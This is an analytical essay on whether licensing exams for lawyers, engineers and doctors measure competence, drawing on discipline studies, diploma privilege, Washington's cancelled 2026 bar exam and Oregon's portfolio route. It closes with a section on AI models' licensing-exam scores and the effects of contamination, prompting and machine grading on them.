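Critics mainly object to using discipline as a measure of competence. State bars disciplined about a quarter of 1% of American lawyers in 2019, and the rest can't all have been good. The rate in Alabama and Iowa was ten times that in Alaska and Rhode Island, which reflects the states' enforcement more than the quality of their lawyers. Most cases involve lawyers who work alone or in small firms, and prosecutors who break the rules are rarely penalized. In California, Black male lawyers were more likely than white male lawyers to be disbarred (1.6% against 1.0%), even after the State Bar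 adjusted for the number of complaints.

Many disciplinary cases also have nothing to do with what the exam covers. Scott and colleagues imagine one lawyer who doesn't return her clients' calls and another who negligently loses a client's property. Both may get the same suspension, but the bar exam doesn't test whether a lawyer returns calls. Karp (2020), a critic of the exam, looked at Illinois's figures and found that incompetent representation wasn't a major source of discipline there.

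These objections do more to weaken the case for the exam as a test of legal knowledge than to weaken the link between scores and discipline. Researchers found that link in California, Tennessee and Connecticut despite the noise in the records. As with doctors, conscientiousness or a better job could explain it, as could money, and the discipline records can't separate these explanations.

### Experienced lawyers who took the exam again

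If the exam tests knowledge that lawyers need, good lawyers should do well on it. In an experiment that Scott and colleagues describe, Foster (2021) gave a simulated version of the multiple-choice paper to 16 practising lawyers whom a rating service had named "super lawyers". None would have passed. Those who had practised longest got the fewest questions right.

The lawyers had no licence at stake, so they had little reason to try hard, and 16 people whom a rating service singled out don't represent the profession. But the small sample alone doesn't explain why all 16 failed. If even a fifth of such lawyers could pass without preparation, the chance that all 16 would fail is 0.8^16, or about 3%.

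The experiment shows that lawyers can do well without remembering all the exam's rules. A tax specialist forgets burglary law because she never uses it, and she looks up what she isn't sure of. Defenders of the exam can answer that a beginner doesn't know what to look up, and that her licence covers burglary as well as tax. They can also say that learning hundreds of rules in a few months shows an ability that remains after the rules are forgotten. Both answers are plausible, but they rely less on the content of the questions, which the test-makers cite as the evidence for the exam.

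Foster's result also undermines one of Anderson and Muller's arguments. California often makes disciplined lawyers retake the bar exam before they can return to practice, and from 2011 to 2018 only 37 of 360 attempts succeeded. Anderson and Muller call this striking evidence of a link between scores and discipline. But most of these lawyers had left law school long before, and lawyers with excellent reputations might not have done much better.

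### Lawyers admitted without an exam

The medical studies couldn't show what happens without a licensing exam, but there is something close to a test of this in law. Many states once licensed graduates of their own law schools without an exam, an arrangement called the diploma privilege. Wisconsin is the only state that still does so, according to *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?*, a 2022 article on the privilege's history.

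In the 1980s, four states ended diploma privilege, which had let law graduates practise without passing the bar exam. *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (Rozema, 2021) uses this change to compare lawyers who needed only a degree with lawyers who also had to pass the exam. The two groups received public sanctions at similar rates for the first ten years of their careers. Small differences appeared after a decade, and larger but still modest ones after two decades.

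This design has a big advantage over the others because the lawyers admitted by diploma include people who would have failed the exam, and studies of scores leave those people out. It also measures the full effect of the requirement, including any benefit from ten weeks of revision. Its weakness is that something else may have changed in those states at about the same time, such as the quality of law students or how actively the disciplinary body pursued misconduct.

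The delay may mean that the exam screens for something lasting, such as diligence, because a lack of legal knowledge should lead to mistakes early, before experience makes up for it. But the delay could also arise because discipline is rare early in a career. In California, almost no lawyer faces it in the first ten years, whatever her score. If that was also true in Rozema's four states, there were too few cases in the first decade to compare.

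Rozema's results are the best evidence that the bar exam protects clients, and they suggest that the protection is small. The exclusion of qualified people is easier to see. Public Citizen's *Does the bar exam protect the public or just punish would-be lawyers?* quotes an estimate by Michael Frisby, Sam Erman and Victor Quintanilla that pass marks kept nearly thirty thousand otherwise qualified people out of the profession in 2019. Some of them will have passed later, so the number permanently excluded is smaller.

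### Washington's cancelled exam

In July 2026 a venue failure in Yakima stopped about 645 people from taking Washington State's NextGen bar exam. This has created a new group of lawyers admitted without a bar exam. The Washington State Bar Association's *Online Admissions* (2026) lists the options the state's supreme court offered the candidates on 6 August: join the bar without an exam, take a make-up exam in Tacoma in September, wait for the February 2027 exam, or withdraw with a refund. The first option was closed to anyone who had ever failed a bar exam in the United States. Eight days later the court refused to widen the offer.

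The failure affected people because of where they were sitting, not how much law they knew, which makes it useful to researchers. But the choices that followed were not random. Candidates who had failed before had to take an exam or give up. Those who wanted to work in another state also had a reason to take one, because admission by court order doesn't carry over to other states (The Daily Record, *New bar exam sees rocky rollout in MD and beyond*). Lee, Levin and Hernández Escontrías (2026), in *Accommodated Bar-Takers Deserve Relief, Too*, object that the court also left out candidates with testing accommodations who had got through parts of the exam despite long delays and interruptions.

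So comparing the lawyers who skipped the exam with the 171 who took it in September would be misleading. It would be fairer to compare everyone who was due to sit for the first time in Yakima, whichever option they chose, with Washington's first-time candidates from the summer before. Even then, the lawyers' first jobs may differ from those of earlier beginners. The Spokesman-Review's *King County Public Defenders Office will 'temporarily' hold jobs* (2026) reported that the office's affected recruits would work under close supervision with smaller caseloads. Good supervision could hide a lack of knowledge.

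Discipline records won't reveal much about this group. At most 474 people (645 minus 171) can have skipped the exam. Suppose a fifth of them, about 95, would have failed, and that the Californian rates for repeaters and first-time passers apply to them. After 35 years, about 26 of the 474 would have a disciplinary record, compared with 18 if all of them had been able to pass. Counts like these vary by four or five in either direction by chance alone, so it might still be unclear in 2061 whether the difference was real.

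Ratings like those the Nevada researchers collected would give an answer much sooner. A direct comparison is also possible in Washington, where lawyers who skipped the exam can take it in 2027 to earn a score that other states accept. The bar association's announcement doesn't make their licences depend on the result, so some could score below the pass mark and go on practising, which almost never happens otherwise. Volunteers who plan to move state aren't typical, but even a few dozen scores from practising lawyers would be useful.

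An older group may be even more useful. In July 2020, during the pandemic, the same court let candidates become lawyers without taking the exam. Sokol (2020), in *Hundreds become lawyers in Washington without bar exam*, reported that hundreds did so and fewer than 80 took the exam. Because so few took it, the lawyers who skipped it should be close to a full year's intake, with much less self-selection than in 2026. They have now practised for about six years, long enough for supervisors and judges to rate them alongside lawyers who qualified in 2019. A researcher would have to allow for the pandemic, which disrupted their first year at work.

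There is no evidence yet of how well the 2026 group practises. Its members could begin the admission process only from 9 October 2026, and supervisors need to see a year or two of a lawyer's work before their ratings mean much.

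## Engineering licences and the other checks on competence

Lawyers in most states pass their exam before they start work, but an American engineer usually sits her last licensing exam after about four years on the job. By then a licensed supervisor knows what her work is like, so there would still be a good deal of evidence about her competence without the exam.

### From the degree to the seal

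Musselman and colleagues call the requirements a "three-legged stool" of education, experience and examination. Once a candidate has an accredited degree, a pass in the FE exam and four years of experience, she sends her state board an account of her work, with references. Board members read the file before they let her take the PE exam. In 2011 a few states, including California and Illinois, let people take the PE exam earlier but didn't license them until they had the experience.

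Boards let candidates make up for a shortfall in one requirement with more of another. By the primer's count, thirty states accepted a degree in engineering technology, a more applied course, typically with one to four extra years of work. Eight states would license someone with no bachelor's degree, and many of those asked for 12 to 25 years of experience instead. The National Society of Professional Engineers goes further in its position *Licensure and Qualifications for Practice* (1999, last revised in 2024), which would excuse people with an engineering doctorate from the FE. None of these substitutions replaces the PE exam.

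The licence lets an engineer take "responsible charge" of a project. She signs the drawings and stamps them with her seal, which makes her legally responsible for them, including the parts that other people drew. Unlicensed engineers can do the calculations but can't issue the design, so one engineer's seal may cover the work of a whole office.

The PE tests a single branch of engineering, yet most states grant a general licence, and NSPE opposes licensing by branch. In those states, no exam would stop a licensed chemical engineer from designing a footbridge, but the state's code of conduct should, because it requires engineers to work only in areas where they are competent. The PE doesn't cover ethics, though many states add a separate test on their rules. Musselman and colleagues, all three licensed engineers, suggest that codes of conduct may be the most significant benefit of licensing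 to the public.

### Engineers who never need a licence

Most people with engineering degrees never get a PE licence. Musselman and colleagues cite estimates of 1.7 million Americans with a bachelor's degree in engineering and 475,000 licensed engineers, or about 28%. Some of the unlicensed graduates have left engineering, so the licensed share of working engineers must be higher. Many unlicensed engineers work under the industrial exemption, which some states adopted in or before the 1950s at the request of utilities and manufacturers. States also can't require engineers who work for the federal government to be licensed.

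Most people who design cars and aircraft do so without a licence. Governments instead check the product, through safety standards and, for aircraft, federal certification, and manufacturers can be sued for selling something dangerous. This works partly because a carmaker can build a prototype and crash it. Nobody builds a trial bridge and loads it until it collapses, so the state has more reason to check the designer.

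Comparing injuries between states with and without the exemption would show very little, because a toaster designed in an exempt state is sold in all the others too. Oil spills and mining disasters led NSPE and NCEES to set up committees on whether the exemptions protect the public well enough. But a disaster at an exempt company is weak evidence for licensing by itself, because licensed engineers have disasters too.

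### What the profession claims for its exams

The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2022) supports the exams as a way to document that engineers have reached a minimum level of competence. Its one piece of evidence is that people with at least four years of supervised experience typically pass the PE at a higher rate than people with less, which suggests the exam measures something engineers learn at work. But the less experienced candidates may differ in other ways, since they come from the states that allow early attempts. A higher pass rate also doesn't show that those who pass go on to produce safer designs.

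ASCE then argues that if people can pass the PE with little or no experience, the exam does not assess minimum competence. It acknowledges in the same policy that some people do pass with less experience. Its remedy is to make everyone get the four years of experience first, which implies that a pass shows minimum competence only in combination with that experience. It adds that a licence, though it permits responsible charge, is "neither a confirmation the individual is ready to be in responsible charge" nor proof of the full body of knowledge a civil engineer needs.

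Otherwise, the argument for the engineering exams is the same as NCBE's for the bar exam, that practitioners chose the content. Musselman and colleagues describe surveys with thousands of replies in the larger branches, and volunteer question writers who follow the testing profession's published standards. Universities also get a breakdown of their students' FE results by topic and use it to improve their courses. This checks the teaching against the exam, but doesn't show how either relates to the quality of engineers' designs.

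### Why design failures are hard to trace to scores

Disciplinary records would give a researcher only a limited way to test the engineering exams against practice. NCEES holds the exam results and state boards share information on disciplinary cases, so she could check whether engineers who needed several attempts at the PE are disciplined more often. But the cases would mostly not concern technical competence. Musselman and colleagues summarize sixteen common provisions of the conduct codes, and most concern honesty, conflicts of interest and payments, which an engineer may violate while being technically excellent. Discipline records raise the same difficulty for the bar exam.

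Design failures would be a better measure, but serious ones are rare. Suppose one engineer in 1,000 is responsible for a serious failure at some point in her career, and that engineers in the bottom half of PE scores are twice as likely to be responsible for one as engineers in the top half. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, a study would have to follow about 70,000 engineers for their whole careers, and it would find about 70 failures.

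It would also have to decide whose failures they were. The seal identifies the engineer who took responsibility, who may not have made the mistake, much as a hospital record names one attending physician for a team. Local officials usually review a building's drawings before they issue a permit, and a second firm may check a large or unusual structure. Design codes also include margins of safety, so a beam that is somewhat too small will often stand for decades. A weak engineer can therefore go through a career without a collapse because other people caught her errors or the safety margins made up for them.

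Reviewers' corrections to a first set of drawings might be better to count, because they are far more common than collapses, come within weeks, and concern technical work. A city could compare the number of serious corrections on each engineer's submissions with her record on the PE, allowing for the type of building. Some reviewers would be stricter than others, but a researcher could adjust for that because each reviewer sees many engineers.

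### What else vouches for a practitioner

The three professions ask for much the same things in different proportions.

| Check | Law | Medicine | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | Usually three years of law school | Usually four years of medical school | Usually a four-year accredited degree |
| Supervised work before a full licence | None in most states | At least a year of residency, usually three or more in practice | About four years |
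| Last written exam | Just after the degree | During residency | After the supervised work |
| Who else sees the work | Judges and opponents in court cases, often nobody for a will | Nurses, pharmacists, other doctors | Plan reviewers and builders, for structures |
| Insurance against mistakes | Optional in most states | Hospitals usually demand it | Clients often demand it |

In most states, nobody has to watch a new lawyer handle a real client before she gets a licence that covers every kind of legal work, so licensing relies more on the exam in law than in the other two professions. A new doctor works among colleagues who may notice her early mistakes. A new lawyer who opens her own office can draft wills for years, and the first person to read one closely may be a lawyer for an heir who is contesting it.

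Insurers and disciplinary bodies act mainly after something has gone wrong. They can still affect who practises, because an insurer that has paid several claims may raise the price or refuse cover, and a doctor without cover will struggle to find a hospital that lets her work. They also have information about real cases, which no exam can provide, though that information may never emerge for a lawyer whose state doesn't require insurance.

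A licence doesn't have to guarantee that its holder can handle every case if she can pass some on, which makes an open-ended profession much easier to enter safely. A family doctor doesn't need to know how to treat every heart condition if she can tell which patients to refer, and the engineers' rule about staying within one's competence works the same way. The licensing exams hardly test whether candidates can tell which cases to pass on, though. NCEES counts correct answers, so a candidate gets the mark for a lucky guess but no credit for recognising that she should ask a colleague.

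### When supervised work replaces the exam

Oregon is the clearest case of a state that lets law graduates replace the bar exam with supervised work. Its supreme court approved the Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination in November 2023, and the ordinary bar exam is still offered. Under Oregon State Bar's *Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination (SPPE) Handbook for Provisional Licensees* (2026), a graduate finds an employer and a supervising lawyer, gets a provisional licence, and does at least 675 hours of legal work. She submits eight pieces of her own writing and records of two client meetings and two negotiations. She must also show that she understands professional ethics and complete law school courses in eight subjects, including contracts, evidence and torts.

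The state's bar examiners, not her employer, then grade the portfolio. Under the Oregon State Bar's *Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination (SPPE) Regulations for Portfolio Submission and Grading* (2025), they first calibrate their marking on sample work, then grade against published criteria, with two examiners reading each piece of writing where reasonably possible. A candidate who started from a template or an AI draft must submit that too, so that graders can see what she changed and judge whether the changes suited the problem.

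The separation matters because the supervisor has an interest in the result. Pampena (2026), in *New Pathways to Practice*, profiles Bayley Rea, who completed the programme in the small town of Milton-Freewater and now practises at the same firm as her supervising lawyer. That is good for a rural firm, but it also shows why a state might not want to rely on the firm's opinion alone.

If each of the twelve pieces has the reliability of 0.30 assumed earlier for a performance task, the average grade over all twelve would have a reliability of 12 × 0.30 / (1 + 11 × 0.30), or 0.84, slightly below NCBE's estimates for the NextGen exam. The pieces aren't quite the fair sample of the candidate's work that this calculation assumes, because she chooses what to submit and her supervisor may have improved the drafts.

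Oregon requires each piece to earn a "qualified" score rather than averaging the grades, and the Oregon State Bar lets a candidate whose work falls short submit new work until she meets every requirement. If examiners approved 80% of a competent candidate's pieces and 30% of an incompetent one's, the competent candidate would need to submit about 15 pieces on average and the incompetent one about 40. The incompetent candidate could go on submitting work indefinitely, but few employers would keep paying a graduate whose work kept failing.

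The results so far are mostly about how long admission takes. According to the handbook, nobody was admitted in less than seven months in the first year, and the average was eleven. Everyone had worked more than the required hours by the time they finished the other requirements. Lewis & Clark Law School's *The First Attorneys Licensed Through Oregon’s SPPE Program* celebrates the first five lawyers to qualify, four of them graduates of the school. It is too early to know how they and their successors will practise, as it is with anyone newly licensed.

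Growth in the number of portfolio candidates could be a problem. Oregon State Bar's *October SPPE Grading Information* (2025) warned candidates that staff had received too many submissions to check them for small errors in advance. In July 2025, 362 people took the state's ordinary exam, according to Oregon State Bar's *Exam Results* (2025). If they had all chosen portfolios, examiners would have had to do about 5,800 readings of written work, assuming two readings per piece and no resubmissions.

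Washington has a similar plan. Washington State Bar News' *Admission by Portfolio Evaluation* describes 825 hours of supervised work, during which a candidate would lead two client meetings and a negotiation and produce six written documents. Examiners and supervisors would judge nine competencies:

- understanding legal processes and sources of law
- grasping the basic concepts of many subjects
- acting professionally and ethically
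- interpreting legal materials
- identifying issues
- doing research
- applying the law to a client's facts
- communicating as a lawyer
- dealing well with clients

Most of the list comes from a study that Merritt and colleagues describe, which used 50 focus groups of new lawyers and their supervisors around the country to identify twelve components of minimum competence. They say that existing bar exams test fewer than half of these. Candidates in Washington would still take an exam, but only an open-book one on state law. The rules went to the state's supreme court in April 2026, and the Washington State Bar Association's *Admission by Portfolio Evaluation* lists them as not yet adopted. The association hopes to take applications in early 2027.

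Examiners would read the written work, but supervisors would score the client meetings, the negotiation and the handling of a workload, which a written exam leaves out. The supervisors' scoring is the weak point. In medicine, Gray and colleagues found that exam scores predicted patients' outcomes and supervisors' ratings didn't. Washington's standardized scoring sheets for particular tasks may do better than a general rating at the end of residency. The state could check this cheaply by having a second lawyer watch a sample of the meetings and score them independently.

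Supporters of these routes have some evidence, but none of it covers how the lawyers later perform in practice. Merritt and colleagues analysed data on more than 4,000 graduates and lawyers connected with two Californian programmes of supervised practice. They conclude that supervised work lets a state assess more skills than an exam can, and that candidates easily find supervisors. They acknowledge that the data do not cover reliability, and that there is no independent measure of competence against which to check either portfolios or exams.

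New Hampshire allows something closer to a direct comparison, because it admits graduates of a practical law school programme, the Daniel Webster Scholars, without the bar exam. In a 2015 study cited by the Washington State Bar News, the scholars did better in standardized client interviews than lawyers admitted in the previous two years, most of whom had passed the exam. But the programme selects its students and trains them to interview clients. The result shows that practice improves interviewing, a skill the bar exam gives nobody a reason to practise.

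Other states are following. New Mexico's supreme court approved a portfolio route in July 2026, also with 675 hours, and Law360 Pulse's *New Mexico Joins States With Alternative Atty License Paths* reports that seven other states have already enacted alternatives to the exam. An exam pass is still easier to use in other states than a portfolio. Oregon's portfolio counts only in Oregon, and fourteen states that admit experienced lawyers from elsewhere ask for a "written bar examination", which the portfolio may or may not satisfy. Wisconsin, the last state with diploma privilege, gave the Uniform Bar Examination for the first time in July 2026. Wisconsin Supreme Court's *First Uniform Bar Examination expands pathway to practice in Wisconsin* presents this as a way to bring in lawyers from other states, with diploma privilege left unchanged.

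### How much of the result belongs to the exam

A licence rests on all of these checks together, so the effect of each depends on what the others catch. Suppose that, of every 100 incompetent applicants, supervised work alone would catch 60 and an exam alone would catch 50. If the two catch people independently, 20 get through both, and dropping the exam raises that to 40. If everyone the exam catches would also have failed under supervision, 40 get through with or without the exam, even though the exam is just as good at spotting incompetence as in the first case.

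Other checks on competence also affect how to interpret the studies of doctors and lawyers. The doctors in the hospital studies had all completed residency, which gave them years to fill whatever gaps the exam exposed, so the studies measure only the link between scores and deaths that remained after that training. Rozema's finding that the bar exam reduces discipline only slightly may mean that the exam is a poor test, or that law schools had already turned away most of the people it would have failed. Neither good work by licensed engineers nor a collapsed bridge would prove whether the PE works, because the engineers had also spent four years under supervision and had their drawings reviewed.

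The most useful evidence therefore comes from places where one check disappears and the rest stay, such as Washington, which cancelled its July 2026 exam. Jack Bog's Blog's *Operation Yakima Recovery* (2026) notes that none of the state justices' rulings on waiving the exam was unanimous and that four of the nine justices dissented from some of them. If the new lawyers do well, their law schools and the close supervision that public defenders agreed to provide will be as plausible an explanation as the missing exam would be if they do badly.

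## How AI systems score on licensing exams

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI launched GPT-4, a language model (a program that learns from a very large body of text to write prose and answer questions), and said it had passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored near the bottom. Casetext, a legal software company, and CodeX, a Stanford research centre, ran the exam and put GPT-4's score at about 298 out of 400. Tech Brew (2024) reported that this was enough to pass in every jurisdiction that used the Uniform Bar Examination.

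### Where the 90th percentile came from

A percentile depends on who else is in the group. NCBE doesn't publish percentiles for the bar exam, and OpenAI gave no source for its percentile for GPT-4. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that OpenAI's figure fits a chart from Illinois's February 2019 exam. Most February candidates are repeaters, who score lower. The median score in Illinois was about 264 for the February group and about 282 for the July group. A score of 298 beats about 90% of February's candidates but only 68% of July's.

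Some people who take the July bar exam have taken it before, so Martínez estimated how GPT-4 would rank among first-time takers. He assumed that their scores follow a bell curve around NCBE's average of 287.6, and worked out the spread from New York's pass rate. To compare GPT-4 with people who could become lawyers, he then removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and performance tasks |
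|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the passing score used here. GPT-4 beat 62% of all first-time candidates, so it beat 31 (62 − 31) of every 69 who passed, or 45%. Martínez gives the 48th percentile in his abstract, but his tables list that figure for a score of 300. On the written half, GPT-4 scored just below the middle of first-time candidates, and the same calculation places it near the bottom of those who passed.

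In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez argues that the written half of the exam is the part closest to a lawyer's daily work. OpenAI's spokesperson answered the site's questions by pointing to the line in the company's technical report that credits Casetext and CodeX with running the exam.

The written score is also the least reliable part of the result. Lawyers on the research team, with no reported training as bar graders, graded GPT-4's essays. They used no marking scheme, compared the essays with sample good answers from Maryland whose marks are unknown, and at first knew which answers came from the model. The pass is much more certain. GPT-4 scored 158 on multiple choice, which Martínez replicated, so it needed only 112 from the written half to reach 270. By his estimates, about 96% of first-time candidates score at least 112 on that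 half.

He also found that GPT-4's score depended on how he prompted it. It got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when he simply asked it to answer, and 79.5% when he first showed it sample questions with explanations. That raised it from the 70th percentile to the 95th among July candidates, about as much as the choice of comparison group had changed the headline figure.

### Law since 2025

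Professors at the University of Maryland's law school have graded AI answers to their final exams on the same curve as their students' answers. These are written law exams marked by experienced examiners, though they aren't licensing exams. In spring 2025, according to The Faculty Lounge's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+* (2025), OpenAI's o3 earned three A+s, an A, an A-minus, two B+s and a B. Three semesters earlier, GPT-4-turbo's answers would have earned between a B+ and a D.

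In spring 2026 the professors repeated the test with GPT-5.5, which earned two A+s, five grades in the A range and a B+, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* Andrew Blair-Stanek, Donald Tobin and their colleagues think progress may be levelling off, though they warn that eight exams are a small sample. Their argument depends on setting aside o3's two lowest grades. They attribute one to human error and the other, in administrative law, to a Supreme Court decision that came after the model's training data ended. If an A+ counts as 4.33 and two of GPT-5.5's A-range grades are A-minuses, GPT-5.5 averaged 3.9 and o3 3.8. Without its two lowest grades, o3 averaged 4.0. The scale stops at A+, so a model that already gets several A+s has little room to show improvement.

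Scores on Japan's bar exam have risen much further. Its multiple-choice section has 77 questions worth 175 points, and many of them ask candidates to judge several statements at once, so one mistake can lose all the marks for a question. In *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination*, Shin (2026) found that GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, averaged 67 points on the 2024 paper, below the pass mark of 93. After he trained it on five years of past papers and had it check its own answers, it averaged 94.7. Shin's *XLaw-JP-27B* (October 2026) reported results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and for a small model that he had adapted to Japanese law and that his company offers free.

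| Points out of 175 | 2024 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | 93 | 99 |
| Average of all candidates | – | 118 |
| Average of successful candidates | – | 126 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67 | – |
| GPT-4.1 after training on past papers | 95 | – |
| XLaw-JP-27B, small adapted model | 129 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 173 | 171 |

In the multiple-choice section of the Japanese exam, Opus 5.5 lost two points on one paper and four on the other. Candidates must also write essays, which these scores do not cover.

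AI models still have trouble with written exams. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026) describes a mock Thai bar exam held in early 2026, in which essays by eight models were mixed with those of 42 law students. Three examiners wrote new questions on partnership and company law and marked the essays without knowing that some were written by AI. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20 out of 30, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16. The conventional pass mark for three questions is 15, although the paper counts only two of the eight models as passing. The models' average score was 13.1.

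*GPBam* (2026) tested 32 models on 81 cases from German public law exams, which ask for a complete legal opinion. Claude Opus 5 scored 76.4 out of 100 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 67.1. The third-best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 43.8, and the median was 30.2.

Some of the best-known AI failures on licensing exams come from outdated models. In *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations*, Khera, Alamian and colleagues (2025) tested language models on true-or-false questions from the preliminary exam for European patent attorneys. OpenAI's o1 did best, with 82% right, but no model reached the 90% they took as the professional standard. They tested a September 2024 preview of o1, so the results are weak evidence about a model released two years later.

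### Medicine and engineering

AI systems began passing medical licensing exams early. *A Comparative Evaluation of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini-Pro in Medical Licensing Exams* describes initial studies in which GPT-3.5 scored at or near the pass mark on all three Steps of the USMLE. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* cites a review that found GPT-4 averaged about 81% across several national licensing exams. *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination* compared four chatbots with human pass marks up to 2024 and found that DeepSeek scored highest, with 89% on Step 1, 93% on Step 2 and 84% on Step 3.

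Journals publish such results slowly. El Natour, Abou Alfa and colleagues (2026) tested five chatbots in February and March 2025 for *Performance of 5 AI Models on United States Medical Licensing Examination*, which came out a year later. Researchers have tested newer models on specialist questions. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* reports that ChatGPT-5, released in August 2025, answered 84.1% of 107 questions correctly, while neurology residents averaged 64.9%. GPT-4o scored only three points lower than ChatGPT-5, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 107 questions.

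The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the people who run a nuclear reactor's controls. Until 2021 it gave applicants a general exam of 50 multiple-choice questions on physics, components and thermodynamics, with a pass mark of 80%. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) gave 14 of these exams to Gemma 4 31B, a model small enough to run on one workstation. It answered 52% of the questions correctly and passed none of the exams. After they trained it on worked answers to other questions and let it search government handbooks, it reached 79.8% and passed eight.

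The eight passes could make a system almost exactly at the pass mark look better or worse than it is. A system or human candidate with an 80% chance of getting each question right would pass about eight of the 14 papers by luck alone. Hwang and colleagues chose a small model because nuclear plants often can't send their documents to an outside company, so their result doesn't show what the strongest models would score. Operators must also pass a written exam on their own plant and an operating test.

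*From KMMLU-Redux to Pro* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of professions. It tested models on the latest exams for 14 Korean licences and applied the official pass rules, which for most licences require 60% overall and at least 40% in every subject. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 12, o1 passed ten and o3 passed nine. o1 had the highest overall accuracy but passed fewer exams than Claude because it was weaker in some individual subjects. Several of the best models did well in medicine but badly in law, which requires knowledge of Korean law. On a second set of questions, drawn from 100 Korean technical qualifications for people with a degree or long experience, o1 answered 81% correctly. The leading models did well in most engineering fields but scored below 80% in mining, architecture and safety management.

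### What can raise a score

Old exam papers circulate online with their answers, so a model may have seen a question during training, a problem researchers call contamination. Hong and colleagues found that about 2% of an earlier Korean question set matched text in a large public collection of web pages, and that more than 5% of its test questions also appeared in its own training examples. The wording of some questions gave away the answer. Models did noticeably worse when the researchers looked only at clean questions.

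One way to check whether a model has memorized answers is to compare its scores on old and new exam papers. Shin found that the small model behind XLaw, before he adapted it, scored between 69 and 94 on Japanese papers from 2019 to 2023 and 88 on the 2026 paper, which had been public only since the middle of that year. If the model had been relying on memorized answers, it should have done better on the old papers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored only two points lower on the 2026 paper than on the 2024 one, so memorization is also unlikely to explain most of its score.

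Another check for memorization is to shuffle the answer options. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports the first perfect score by a language model on an officially released copy of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Shuffling the options and changing the prompt made no meaningful difference to the score, whereas different prompts had moved GPT-4's score by nearly nine points in 2023. Shuffling rules out the possibility that the model memorized the letter of each right answer, but not that it memorized the text.

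People also practise on old papers, which isn't considered cheating, but the reactor exam shows why training an AI system on them is different. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took 40 of the 50 questions on each paper straight from a public bank of more than 2,000 questions for that type of reactor. Anyone who had memorized the whole bank would score at least 40, the pass mark. The exam could still work for people, because learning thermodynamics is probably easier than memorizing 2,000 answers, but a computer can easily store the bank. Hwang and colleagues therefore removed every question with matching text from their training data, though some reworded versions remained.

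Unlike a human candidate, a model can also take the same exam several times and combine its answers. Shin ran each question four times and took the most common answer, which raised his adapted model's score from an average of 115 points to 129 on the 2024 exam. Single runs of one system differed by 10 to 16 points. On the 2025 exam, two of the four runs scored far above the pass mark overall but fell short of the minimum in constitutional law.

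Written answers are slow and expensive to mark, so researchers often have another model do it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on the 2025 exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice test, and the team's trials on past papers had also gone well. But the official examiners failed all three on the written judgment, and marks from model graders often differed from the examiners'.

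The Thai study shows that machine graders can agree with one another and still miss a way of marking that the rules allow. The three examiners and 26 models each marked the same 15 essays. Their marks were close on the ten essays where the official rules settled the mark. The other five answered a question on which a candidate could reach the right result without citing the section that decided the case. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 out of 10 and the third gave them 1 or 2, and the rules support either reading. Twenty-two models marked roughly as the two lenient examiners did, and none consistently marked as the strict one did.

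The study measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Three leading models reached 0.77 across the 15 essays, while the human examiners reached 0.36. If those models were used as graders, they could show high consistency and would give good marks to an AI candidate that tends to reach the right answer without citing the authority for it. Close agreement between two machine judges, such as *JFinBench* (2026) found on Japanese financial exams, is therefore weak evidence that a human examiner would give the same marks.

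Some researchers also rewrite or leave out questions before testing models. Hong and colleagues had people turn pictures into written descriptions where they could. A description such as "the X-ray shows fluid at the base of the left lung" gives the model part of the diagnosis. Khera and colleagues left questions with long patent claims and diagrams out of their main comparison because some models couldn't process them. Hwang and colleagues kept the diagrams, arguing that a text-only test would drop the questions that test whether someone can read an engineering drawing.

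### Changing the questions

Removing the answer options is a simple way to test how much a model relies on them. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on 2,576 medical questions, including USMLE-style ones, with and without the options. The models averaged 82.3% with the options and 50.9% when they had to write their own answers. All twelve did significantly worse without the options, including GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored highest without them.

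Guessing explains part of the fall. Suppose a model knows the answers to 50.9% of the questions and each question has four options. If it guessed blindly on the rest, it would get a quarter of them right and score 50.9 + 49.1/4, or about 63%. The other 19 points must come from something else. The model may recognize the right answer when it sees it, or eliminate the wrong ones, skills that also help human candidates. Some questions may also be unfair without their options. If a question asks for the best next step, two answers may be defensible when only one of them was among the options.

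*MRI-Eval* (2026) found a similar drop in scores in a narrower subject, the physics of MRI and the operation of one manufacturer's scanners. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 96.6% of questions correctly with the answer options and 61.1% without them. With the options, five models scored within four points of one another, so those scores would be of little help to a hospital choosing between them.

*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) addresses the fairness problem by screening more than 38,000 questions from Polish medical exams. Its strictest filter selects those that still make sense without answer options. In other questions, the paper replaces the right answer with "None of the answers is correct". A model that picks the most familiar option will then choose a wrong treatment, while one that can identify the right treatment can detect that it is missing. All the changes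 together suit 68% of the questions.

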